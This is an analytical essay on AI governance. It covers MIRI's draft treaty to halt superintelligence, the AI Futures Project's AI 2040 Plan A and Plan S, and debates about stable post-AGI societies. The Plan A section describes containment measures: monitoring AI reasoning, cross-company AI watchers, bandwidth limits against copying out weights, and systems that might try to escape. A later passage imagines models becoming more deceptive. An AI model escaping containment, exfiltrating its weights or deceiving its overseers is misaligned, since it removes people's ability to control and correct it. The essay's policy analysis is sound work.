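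Nuclear deterrence has no exit either and has lasted for more than 70 years, but it is an imperfect guide to AI. Today's AI systems can help develop their successors, whereas existing missiles don't make new ones easier to build, so the breakout time may keep shrinking even if nobody breaks a rule. Deterrence between rivals also doesn't protect against a danger that they all accept. Barnett and Scher note that two countries could promise not to seek dominance over each other and still rush to build superintelligence for the money.

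### The draft treaty and its exits

In November 2025 MIRI's team published a much more specific version of the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft treaty articles and a commentary on the choices behind them. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

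The treaty bans any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Several models from 2025 were already over the limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

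The treaty's most controversial part is a ban on some AI research, which Scher and colleagues included because better algorithms could eventually let a small, unmonitored cluster produce a dangerous system. By one estimate they cite, improvements in algorithms divide the computation needed for a given level of ability by three every year. If a dangerous system would take 10^27 operations today, it would take 10^24, the treaty's limit, after a little over six years, and 10^22 after about ten and a half. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s running at full speed would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about a week to perform 10^22.

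A halt that restricted only chips would therefore get weaker every year, even if every country obeyed it. If the research ban cut the yearly improvement in methods from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the computing power needed for a dangerous system would take about 38 years to fall to the limit and 63 years to fall within reach of the small cluster. The treaty's technical body could also lower the limits as methods improved, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong. A scenario that ended in 2032 with the treaty in force would stop before these problems appeared.

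The team wants the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The details are open to debate, but the conditions for lifting it might include:

- a field of alignment research that has successfully solved problems for years
- a consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single development project that the whole world can monitor.

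Leaders could also insist on progress with unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems before they lifted the restrictions.

These are conditions for continuing safely, and like Ord's existential security, they leave largely open what kind of society should result. They are still more useful than "when it is safe", since governments could argue about whether a particular condition has been met. The consensus will be the hardest to recognise. A ban on powerful systems also prevents researchers from testing their methods on them, and years of success with weaker systems may prove little about superintelligence. The monitored project could supply better evidence, but somebody would first have to decide that it was safe enough to begin.

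The draft is much more precise about who decides. An Executive Council governs the treaty, and at first its only members are the United States and China. The treaty has no end date. The Council holds a review conference every three years and can amend the treaty only by consensus, so either country could keep the halt in place by refusing to agree. This protects the halt if one government loses patience, but it would also let one government prolong the halt after the danger had passed, perhaps because it benefited from the existing balance of power.

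Any country may also withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. If it then tried to build superintelligence, however, another article would let members take "Protective Actions" against it, as they may against anyone who tries, inside or outside the treaty. As a last resort, these include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft thus keeps the threat of sabotage that deterrence relies on, and adds inspections, written limits and a review of each attack by the Council.

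Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement may fail before anyone meets the conditions. If leaders suspected a covert project, they might have to weigh the risk that the project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A country preparing for a halt should decide in advance what it would do in that situation, so that it doesn't have to decide in a panic.

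The halt can be modelled as a temporary state with two exits. Suppose that each year it has a 2% chance of ending because people have met the conditions and a 2% chance of collapsing. It would then last 25 years on average and have even odds of ending well. If better inspections halve the chance of collapse, the odds of ending well rise to two in three. If the research ban also makes alignment research half as likely to succeed, the odds return to even. The boundary between banned and permitted research may therefore matter as much as the inspections. Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover only work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, but some experiments that would help researchers understand advanced systems could also help them build such systems.

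A pause with a fixed end date avoids the argument over when to end it. The team thinks a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk compared with the present race, but might not be enough. A known end date would also give companies a reason to stockpile chips and prepare for that date, and the race might then resume faster than before.

### What a slower pace is for

By 2026 the leaders of AI companies were discussing slower progress too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, two months after a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, his essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for the others.

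These steps deal with speed and oversight. In the two-exit model, slowing everything equally leaves the odds unchanged. The evaluators could change the odds if they find dangerous behaviour that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore, and coordination would then give the company time to fix it without falling behind its competitors. Neither step requires a picture of the final society, so companies that disagree about the future could still accept both.

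Companies that slow down need to know what would justify speeding up again. If they are waiting for better alignment methods, they should be moving staff and computing power to that research during the slowdown. If they are waiting for governments to write laws, they should say which laws. Without a condition for speeding up, the company furthest ahead has the most to gain from declaring that everyone has been careful enough, and it may also have the systems that evaluators understand least.

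## AI 2040: Plan A, a path with a written ending

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a slowdown and what should end it. In the scenario, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", American and Chinese leaders follow Plan A to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the idea behind the plan is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

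The story runs forward from the present, as an exploratory scenario does, but its writers steer it towards an outcome they want. They assume that American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves normally and cheats when it is to their advantage. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the drafts, still found it hard to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that many readers had the same trouble, and that the writers have a supplement that separates the two.

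### From a treaty to a handover

The 2028 presidential election in the story is mostly about AI. In 2029, according to the supplementary *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, AI research that needs large amounts of computing power stops for about six months. The American president also offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it shares American worries about the speed of change and, since it is losing the race, would gain from an enforced tie.

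Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. In the plan, as Alexander's introduction on Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments take joint control of new chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They use sales records to trace existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too big to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them this way. The governments then move all these chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

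Each country could also destroy the other's chips if the agreement failed, as in the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. To make that easier, the United States would put data centres in Mongolia, and China would build some in Canada.

From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise together, and people everywhere can use the results. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, the ceiling stops rising. The plan assumes that guards can keep these systems inside a data centre even if the systems want to escape, which would not be true of a superintelligence. People read the systems' written reasoning, and AI systems from other companies watch everything they do. Under these conditions, millions or even billions of the expert-level systems work on alignment, along with cancer, poverty and most other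 problems.

Alexander says that the data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives a limit of about one megabyte a second. At that speed, copying out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 12 days if the transfer used the whole connection. The limit alone would protect only much larger models. For smaller ones, the plan relies on the watchers and on a public record of everything that leaves a research centre.

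Around 2040, if people have become very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over the most serious powers, such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says the story moves quickly at this point only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AI systems want until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

### Why the plan has to finish

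The halt in the mid-2030s could in principle last for a century, but Alexander argues for finishing within a decade or two, partly because treaties fail. The main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

A made-up example shows how a fragile treaty limits the length of the path. Suppose governments fix the date of the handover in advance. Each year, researchers have a 15% chance of finding a way to make AI systems trustworthy, if they haven't already. The plan succeeds if they find one by the handover and the treaty holds until then.

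| Years until handover | Researchers have succeeded | Plan succeeds if the treaty has a 5% risk of collapse each year | Plan succeeds if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 43% | 53% |
| 10 | 80% | 48% | 73% |
| 20 | 96% | 34% | 79% |
| 30 | 99% | 21% | 73% |

The best date is about nine years away with the fragile treaty and 17 or 18 years away with the sturdier one, under which the plan is far more likely to work.

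Under Plan A, governments wait until they are confident rather than fixing the date in advance. If they could recognise success immediately, the plan would have about a 75% chance of succeeding even with the fragile treaty, because success would be three times as likely as collapse in any year. Being able to tell when alignment is solved is therefore very valuable, which helps explain why the AI Futures Project wants so many outsiders to check the research.

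The 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss also limits the time available. The group assumes that China hides as many chips as it can and trains a dangerous military AI on them. It calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. In an AI Futures Project discussion on the forum LessWrong, this estimate baffled one reader, since the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The reply was that the secret project would have computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. The secret project therefore has about 1/200 of the computing power that went into research before the pause. If progress were proportional to computing power, it would need 200 years to do a year's work. The group's much shorter estimate allows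 for a lot of help from leaked ideas and clever methods.

Better chips and algorithms also limit Plan A, because they would eventually let dangerous training runs escape inspection, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty. The plan is meant to delay this by getting most of its progress from more chips instead of better algorithms. The group prefers chips because governments could destroy them if the agreement collapsed, whereas researchers would still know the algorithms.

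Alexander adds an argument missing from the main text, that the longer people wait for safe AI, the longer they live with other dangers it might remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks this argument alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the other arguments do, but still one of decades rather than centuries.

Building so many chips is risky because, if the treaty collapsed in 2036, companies would have far more computing power than in 2030 and could race faster. Mowshowitz reports that Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Part of the group's answer is that the two countries would destroy each other's chips, but that works only if leaders would carry out the threat in a crisis. A reader on LessWrong also pointed out that published research would help laggards catch up, so after a collapse dozens of companies might be able to build superintelligence,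 up from one or two.

Rapid growth could strain the treaty as well. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years, and America could then crush China. The treaty therefore also has to cover robots and factories, and it confines AI-assisted industry to zones that all sides can inspect.

### Plan S

The scenario also sketches Plan S, a nearly complete halt to AI research of unspecified length. The AI Futures Project takes it seriously, and one of the writers told LessWrong readers that it "might even be better than Plan A". The project's main objection is that the agreement would probably break down eventually and the race would resume.

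Plan S also gives up more advanced AI's help with research. Suppose this cuts the yearly chance of solving alignment from 15% to 2%. To match the 75% odds in the earlier example, the treaty's yearly risk of collapse would have to be below 0.67%, so it would have to last 150 years on average.

A collapse need not be final, although that comparison treats it as final. One reader proposed that governments destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories. Rebuilding them could take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the treaty. As some evidence for a figure like that, another participant mentioned that China has been trying since about 2019 to build the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine, and that its prototype had yet to produce a working chip.

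The group replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that secret projects would matter more. In a world with few other computers, 100,000 hidden chips could be a large advantage. The group described a 2040 in which negotiators still cannot agree on how to restart AI development, while a secret project is only a few years from automating its own research. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years of use and that spies would probably find the project. People could study now how long chips last, how likely spies are to find a secret project, and how fast a chip industry can recover. The answers would help settle the choice more than further argument about treaties in general.

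In Plan S as written, chip factories keep expanding slowly. Another reader thinks this is a mistake because the expansion would make the race much faster after a collapse. A different variant, "Plan A*", reverses Plan A's approach by restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. The participant who suggested it thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years.

Plan S is much vaguer about what comes after the pause, and the writer who drafted it said that it trails off without a definite outcome. Some supporters would use the time to raise human intelligence and leave the hard questions to wiser people. The writer doubted that a large rise across the whole population could happen in less than about 40 years, and noted that many people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry has a simpler hope,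 that the great powers of 2126 will get on as well as France and Germany do today and could then restart AI development far more safely. All these supporters need a reason to think that the world will improve during the pause, though not a picture of the final society.

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S but does not think attempting Plan A would be hopeless. He expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. According to Mowshowitz, Soares also thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether. Leaders would have to heed that warning after years of extraordinary growth, when they would have the most to give up by stopping.

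### Whether governments would agree and keep agreeing

The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz replies that people who do not expect superintelligence soon are right to oppose Plan A, since it would impose large burdens to prevent something they think will not happen.

Other critics accept the danger but doubt that Plan A is politically realistic. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government would leave such powerful companies in private hands. The reader thinks the Defense Production Act lets the government take them over, and that a presidential candidate who promised to do so could beat one with a more complicated plan. The United States has taken drastic measures before, such as banning alcohol. This is a good objection because a takeover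 would give the executive branch control of the best AI systems, which Plan A is designed to avoid.

The scenario also treats China largely as a single actor. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that Xi Jinping and his circle would make the decision, and that the deal might make ordinary Chinese people much richer while weakening their rulers. Someone replied that those rulers would be in greater danger if the United States built superintelligence first.

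That reply assumes that China stays behind. In the debate over *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the same forum, the *AI 2040* side conceded that its argument for China's agreement would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal. But there may never be a time when both governments think they are losing, or are equally afraid of the technology itself.

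In the same reply, the group defended the lack of a detailed structure for settling disputes. Under Plan A, countries have published research and the ability to destroy each other's chips, but must otherwise "muddle through" case by case, a method Lindblom described. The plan therefore relies on improvisation for much of the middle, even though its ending is unusually detailed. The group says it would welcome a better institution if anyone can design one.

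Another LessWrong critic described how that improvisation might go. An Indian company publishes a method that is supposed to make its AI smoother to use, but academics suspect that it also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time they have spoken to their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that the models are becoming more deceptive, and the president has to choose between accepting this and threatening other countries. The critic doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half this way, and would rather restrict chips, which inspectors can see.

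Canadians might also refuse to host Chinese data centres that their ally intends to bomb in an emergency. Mowshowitz thinks this would be one of the easier problems to solve if they were paid enough. The slow regulator is a more serious worry, because the plan needs it to make good decisions year after year.

The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to adopt its plan in full. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth telling people what would be good, even if they probably will not listen. Greenblatt argues that partial or clumsy versions of the plan would help, because inspections and published research would achieve a lot on their own.

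### Publishing the research

Plan A requires companies to publish almost all of their AI research immediately. They keep some of the data and a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) secret. Anyone can buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* justifies this rule mainly as a way to prevent bad regulation. Officials will have to decide which methods are too dangerous, and at present the best-informed experts work for the companies they would be regulating. Publication lets academics and rivals check a company's claims. It also makes it much harder for a company or government to give its models hidden loyalties, and it weakens the incentive to race, since a company that finds a better algorithm has to share it at once.

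Some critics doubt this last effect, because the first company to use a method still gains an advantage and researchers like to publish. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's writers, found an argument of this kind compelling, according to a podcast host who interviewed him, and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation. That makes the critic's story about the slow regulator more troubling.

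A reader also argued that when people are this uncertain, they should prefer policies they can change later, but governments could not make published algorithms secret again. Another worried that new methods could turn models that anyone can already download into dangerous ones.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares full publication with two more secretive arrangements. The group guesses that under full publication, about 67% of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects. If the research were done on a guarded site that released only edited reports, about 47% would leak, because researchers would remember what they had learned when they left. If they could not leave, 14% would leak. All three figures are very rough, but they suggest that publishing everything gives away only 20 percentage points more than a guarded site that researchers can leave. The group's main remedy for leaks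 is to produce fewer new algorithms.

Secrecy has another weakness. If only the American and Chinese governments knew a method for building superintelligence on a few chips, each could secretly use it, and the agreement would depend on trust. But this is a reason to keep anyone from discovering such a method, and it does not show that the public should have it.

The reader's point about reversibility still holds despite these replies. A government could start with guarded sites and publish more once it knew that its regulators were coping, but if it published everything at the start, it could not make that information secret again. The AI Futures Project would answer that regulators most need outside help at the beginning. Whether that help is worth the loss of flexibility depends on how much worse regulators would do without it, which nobody has tested.

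### The ending

After the handover, humans keep what Alexander calls the policy layer of government. The American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday decisions, but AI systems control the sovereignty layer and can refuse orders to support a coup or to launch nuclear missiles without cause. These refusals are meant to remove the dangers that made the earlier years unstable.

The boundary between the layers could be hard to draw. If a president sent the army into a state that had refused to accept an election result, the president might call it law enforcement and the governor a coup. The AI systems would have to decide who was right, and their decision would settle who governed. Humans would therefore control policy only on questions that the AI systems agreed were policy.

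People also have to choose the AI systems' values before they hand over power. Alexander expects that each country will either give AI systems its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the systems to settle conflicts by bargaining in ways humans may not understand. This is more pluralist than aiming every system at a single idea of the good, but the bargain will favour whoever has the most to offer.

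In the epilogue, each person receives a ticket worth, on average, about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and can keep it or sell it. Settlers may organise their societies as they like, but slavery and torture are forbidden.

Readers disagreed about what a market in tickets would do. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects that today's distribution of wealth would become permanent, because rich people could buy other people's galaxies and leave behind an underclass that was wealthy only by 2026 standards. Its author would still be grateful for Plan A's future, which is better than at least 95% of the futures the author expects. A LessWrong reader doubted that the rich could afford many tickets, since all the money on Earth might buy out only a small minority of people. If they could afford it and nine in ten people sold their tickets to the richest 1%, that group would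 own 91% of the reachable universe.

The same reader worried more about people who kept their tickets. Some would found societies based on religious or political fanaticism, and the ban on slavery and torture would not prevent everything that might go wrong there. A defender of the scenario replied that mutual tolerance has worked better than fighting over religion, and that no society was likely to keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. Wei Dai, who often writes about such problems on LessWrong, asked what would stop believers from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful forever. Once one group did this, others might copy it to prove their loyalty. The defender expected only a small share of settlers to do so and suggested banning permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

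Someone would have to enforce these rules across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a settled galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years. Later punishment would then be a weak deterrent. The paper proposes sending a superintelligent guardian with every spacecraft. Settlers would be free to differ only within limits that somebody had programmed before they left, and mistakes in those limits would be extremely hard to correct.

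The AI Futures Project intends the division of space in its epilogue as a concrete example of a possible solution, not as its final answer. When a reader asked why people would not let superintelligence solve moral philosophy before they signed a treaty about the cosmos, one of the writers replied that this is "basically the right move" and that people should mostly leave these questions to AI systems by then. The writer also admitted that making AI systems good enough at philosophy could be very difficult, and wished that the group had thought about it more carefully. The group is relying largely on the years in which many people would have access to AI systems of roughly human ability.

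Read this way, the epilogue is a worked example, but it can become a commitment if people start to rely on it. Once billions of people expect to own a galaxy, a government that wants to reconsider will have to take away what they were expecting. *How to make the future better* recommends delaying decisions about space, and Plan A could do so without changing anything else in the plan before 2040.

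### What would stand without the ending

The case for the treaty on chips does not depend on Plan A's ending. A supporter of Plan S would also want to know where the chips are, and someone who wanted only to keep terrorists away from advanced AI could use the same inspections. The six-month halt and much of the research on keeping AI systems under control can also be justified without that ending.

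The rising ceiling depends more on the destination. Governments let companies build AI systems as capable as the best human experts partly because those systems are supposed to solve alignment, so that people can safely hand over power. If people never intended to hand over power or build superintelligence, they would still have economic reasons to want such systems but less reason to accept the danger. They could stop at a lower level, as the group recommends if control methods prove too weak.

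The plan also needs an early promise about sharing wealth. The promise does not have to include galaxies, but people have to believe they will get something. Under the plan, other countries join the agreement in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of future income. Americans receive a dividend that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Mowshowitz thinks the group's economic forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan could survive much slower growth.

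The deadline depends on the ending most of all. Decaying treaties, hidden chips and cheaper computing are reasons to leave the middle of the path quickly only if the next stage is safer. In Plan A it is safer because trustworthy AI systems guard the most dangerous weapons and can stop humans from cheating. Someone who rejects that handover still faces the same dangers, and has to find either a treaty that can last much longer or another society in which those dangers no longer matter.

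## The search for a stable good society after AGI

Someone who rejects the handover in Plan A needs an alternative society that would last. A small group of researchers asks which good societies could last once AI systems do nearly all the work, before recommending a path to one. They call such a society an equilibrium, meaning that it lasts because nobody who could change it would gain by doing so.

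### Why economies and states look after people

People in rich countries mostly live fairly well today, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why that might not continue even if AI makes everyone richer. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Ideas spread through human minds, so a culture that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. AI could end all this dependence without anyone intending harm.

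AI could remove a government's financial reason to fund schools. Suppose that educating a child costs $150,000 and adds $250,000 to the taxes that the child will later pay. Even a government that cares nothing about children gains $100,000 by educating one. If AI takes over most work and the extra tax falls to $20,000, the government loses $130,000 per child. Schools would then depend entirely on voters, who may still insist on good ones.

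Voters' power also depends partly on being needed. Governments listen to citizens who could strike, emigrate or refuse to fire on a crowd, and these threats weaken as machines take over the work. People might keep the right to vote but have less and less influence over what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce each other. Companies that earn money from AI can spend it on lobbying, and people who get their opinions from AI systems may not object.

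Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. If competitors are replacing teams with software, it is sensible for a manager to do the same, and an AI system that faithfully serves the company will help. Solving alignment in the usual sense therefore might not prevent it. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses ways to limit the influence of AI, but concedes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

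One objection is that people can benefit from work they don't do. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. After AGI, AI systems could likewise do the work while human values direct it. Carlsmith thinks humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work, but that human values could remain competitive.

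People who no longer work would need property or an income that nobody can take away from them. Oil-rich countries are probably the nearest existing case, because their governments can raise money without many workers. Among these countries, Norway gives its people a very good standard of living, while most people in Equatorial Guinea are poor. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its first big oil field in 1969. Two countries are weak evidence, but they suggest that a society can protect people whose work it does not need if it sets up the protection while it still needs their work.

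### Competing with rivals that only want to grow

David Duvenaud helped convene a workshop in July 2025, the first of three on these questions. The organizers hoped for insight into "which positive equilibria are stable, if any", according to the announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*. Carlsmith gave a keynote on whether people with good values will lose to rivals who sacrifice those values for power.

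He thinks writers on this subject often confuse two problems. The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. An agreement is hard to reach, but both sides want one because it could help them both. The second problem, in which one side has an advantage because of what it values, is harder to solve.

Many people assume that no such advantage exists, because a good agent can copy whatever its rivals do to gain power and then use it differently. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. For example, someone who wants to create happy lives and a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they build.

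The assumption fails against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want to grow and consume as fast as possible and have no further use for what they take. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while a paperclip maker would not, since it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. Nobody can bargain with locusts to stop the waste, because the waste is what they want. Good agents may also be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie, have fragile human bodies to protect, or stop to think while others act.

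A small disadvantage can become large if it compounds. Suppose that anyone who reinvests all their income grows 5% richer each year. One group owns 99% of all resources and spends a tenth of its income on leisure, art and care for the weak, so it grows at 4.5%. A rival owns the remaining 1% and reinvests everything. The rival catches up when (1.05/1.045)^*t* = 99, which takes about 960 years. If AI raises the rival's growth to 80% a year and the larger group's to 72%, the rival catches up in about 100 years.

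Strategy-stealing would solve this problem, because the larger group could also reinvest everything and keep its 99%. But the group would have to put off whatever it wanted the resources for, and people who hope to enjoy their own lives can't wait 960 years.

Finite resources could stop the rival before it catches up. In the slow version, the larger group would have become about 2.5 billion billion times richer by the time the rival caught up. If physical limits stop growth once the larger group is a billion times richer, growth ends after about 470 years in the slow version, when the rival has only 9% of the total, and after 38 years in the fast version, when it has about 5%. To get more, the rival would have to buy resources from the larger group or take them.

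The larger group's share has fallen, but it is far richer than when it began, and it can go on living as it likes if its property is secure. It can also refuse to sell. This is a good reply to the claim that slower growth always means defeat, but it assumes that someone will protect the property of people who may by then be much weaker than their neighbours. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud described the best available plan as basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

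The larger group could also use its power while it has it, by forbidding anyone to grow faster than 4.5% or by taxing growth above that rate. Even in the fast version, it owns about 91% of everything after 50 years, so it has decades to act, provided its members notice the danger and agree on what to do. Carlsmith considers such limits the classic answer, but he finds them frightening. Somebody would have to watch for dangerous new rivals and stop them while they were still weak, which he compares to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The enforcer could also become a tyranny, or end all growth and discovery. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restriction, at least on locusts.

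How much locusts should be restricted depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, because whoever reaches a distant place first can fortify it with few resources, while attackers have to send everything a long way. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter acknowledged a serious counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets. These are guesses about a kind of war that nobody has fought, so they don't justify much confidence in leaving locusts alone.

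Carlsmith is also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. The locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and beat each other, and perhaps any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk transcript from the second workshop, Millidge (2026) asks how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. Evolution gives some reason for hope, since it is competitive and still produced animals that care for their young and help each other. But that care developed in creatures that had to raise offspring and live in groups, and AI systems may have to do neither. Carlsmith thinks people should not try unrestrained competition, since it could plausibly be terrible.

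### Whether rival states have to treat people badly

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told the July workshop that states face similar pressure. His argument comes from joint work with Allan Dafoe, and Schaeffer (2025) sets it out step by step in notes in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies. Institutions that compete well therefore tend to spread, whatever they do for people. A technology that looks harmless can then make life worse by giving an advantage to states that treat their citizens badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

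Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises are nearly obvious, but the conclusion holds only if competition is so fierce that treating people well puts a state at a disadvantage. For much of the past century, states that educated their citizens and paid them properly also did well in markets and wars. MacInnes's defenders can reply that this was because industrial economies needed skilled workers. Carlsmith adds that a hundred years is a small sample for judging which political systems compete best.

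Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, spoke next and disputed MacInnes's conclusion. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones multiply, to argue that two competing states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves welfare.

A simpler game than Patell's shows why having only two states might help. Each year, two governments choose whether to spend money on their citizens or on weapons. If both choose citizens, each gets 3 points. A government that arms alone gets 5 because it can bully the other, which gets 0. If both arm, each gets 1. Suppose each government spends on its citizens until the other arms, then arms every year after that. A government that arms first gains 2 points that year and loses 2 in every later year. Arming is worthwhile only if the government gives each year less than half the weight of the year before.

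The peaceful outcome is fragile. If a state took ten years to notice that its rival was arming, the rival would keep spending on its citizens instead only if it gave each year at least 93% as much weight as the year before. And if one year's lead were enough to win permanently, a state that armed would never suffer the later losses that would otherwise deter it. With twenty states, the others can punish one that arms only by neglecting their own citizens, so each has a reason to leave the punishment to the rest.

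Patell's result therefore gives planners a possible destination, a world with two states that can observe each other and cannot win by surprise. It doesn't show how the world would come to have only two competitors or what would keep a third from appearing. But it shows that MacInnes's argument doesn't always hold, and that the number of competitors and the speed of detection are worth trying to influence.

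### What could hold a good society together

At the July workshop, Duvenaud did not find the plausible trajectory he was looking for. The second workshop met in San Diego in December. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* listed talks on subjects including the economics of advanced AI, competition and values. The third was scheduled for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, participants would discuss what good stable states people might hope to reach, and Paul Christiano would speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future". The organisers do not seem to have published a summary of the third workshop like the one Duvenaud wrote in 2025, so it is unclear whether anyone there offered a more convincing answer.

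One of several proposals for holding a good society together is the right to leave, as in Nozick's meta-utopia, where a community that treated its members badly would lose them. But some authority has to make powerful communities let people go, and nobody can leave that authority. A community could also design digital minds that never want to leave, however badly it treats them. To prevent that, the authority would need the power to decide what kinds of minds people may create, even though the arrangement is meant to stop anyone from imposing their values. Exit rights also don't solve the growth problem, because rivals can slowly outgrow a pleasant community even if everyone is free to leave it.

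Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, whose subject for the Berkeley workshop was "Coasian Bargaining at Scale", would rely on better bargains. The economist Ronald Coase showed that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will make every deal that benefits all of them. In practice, finding partners, negotiating and enforcing an agreement often cost more than the deal is worth. AI agents representing individual people could do this work very cheaply.

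If an airline makes $2,000 from a night flight that wakes 1,000 people, each of whom would pay $3 to sleep, cancelling the flight would be worth $1,000 more than flying it. But if each neighbour must spend $5 worth of time negotiating, the flight takes off. If AI agents can negotiate for ten cents a person, the neighbours could pay the airline $2,500 to cancel, and everyone would be better off. The agents would still have to deal with neighbours who pretend to like the noise so that others will pay.

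Such bargains could be quite stable, because people who have already found the best available deal gain nothing by leaving it. But these bargains protect people only in proportion to what they have to offer. If the neighbours have no money, the flight goes ahead. Carlsmith makes the same point about markets, which satisfy the preferences of whoever can pay. Two AI systems whose only goals were staples and paperclips could trade profitably with each other in a world with no conscious beings. Bargaining through AI agents is therefore a promising way to run a society in which everyone already owns something, but it does not solve the problem that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

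A coalition of humans and AI systems could also protect its members. It would share the gains from its bargains and spend part of them on common defences, such as secure software and early warning of engineered diseases. Even AI systems much more capable than any human might join, because membership would be worth more to them than anything they could seize.

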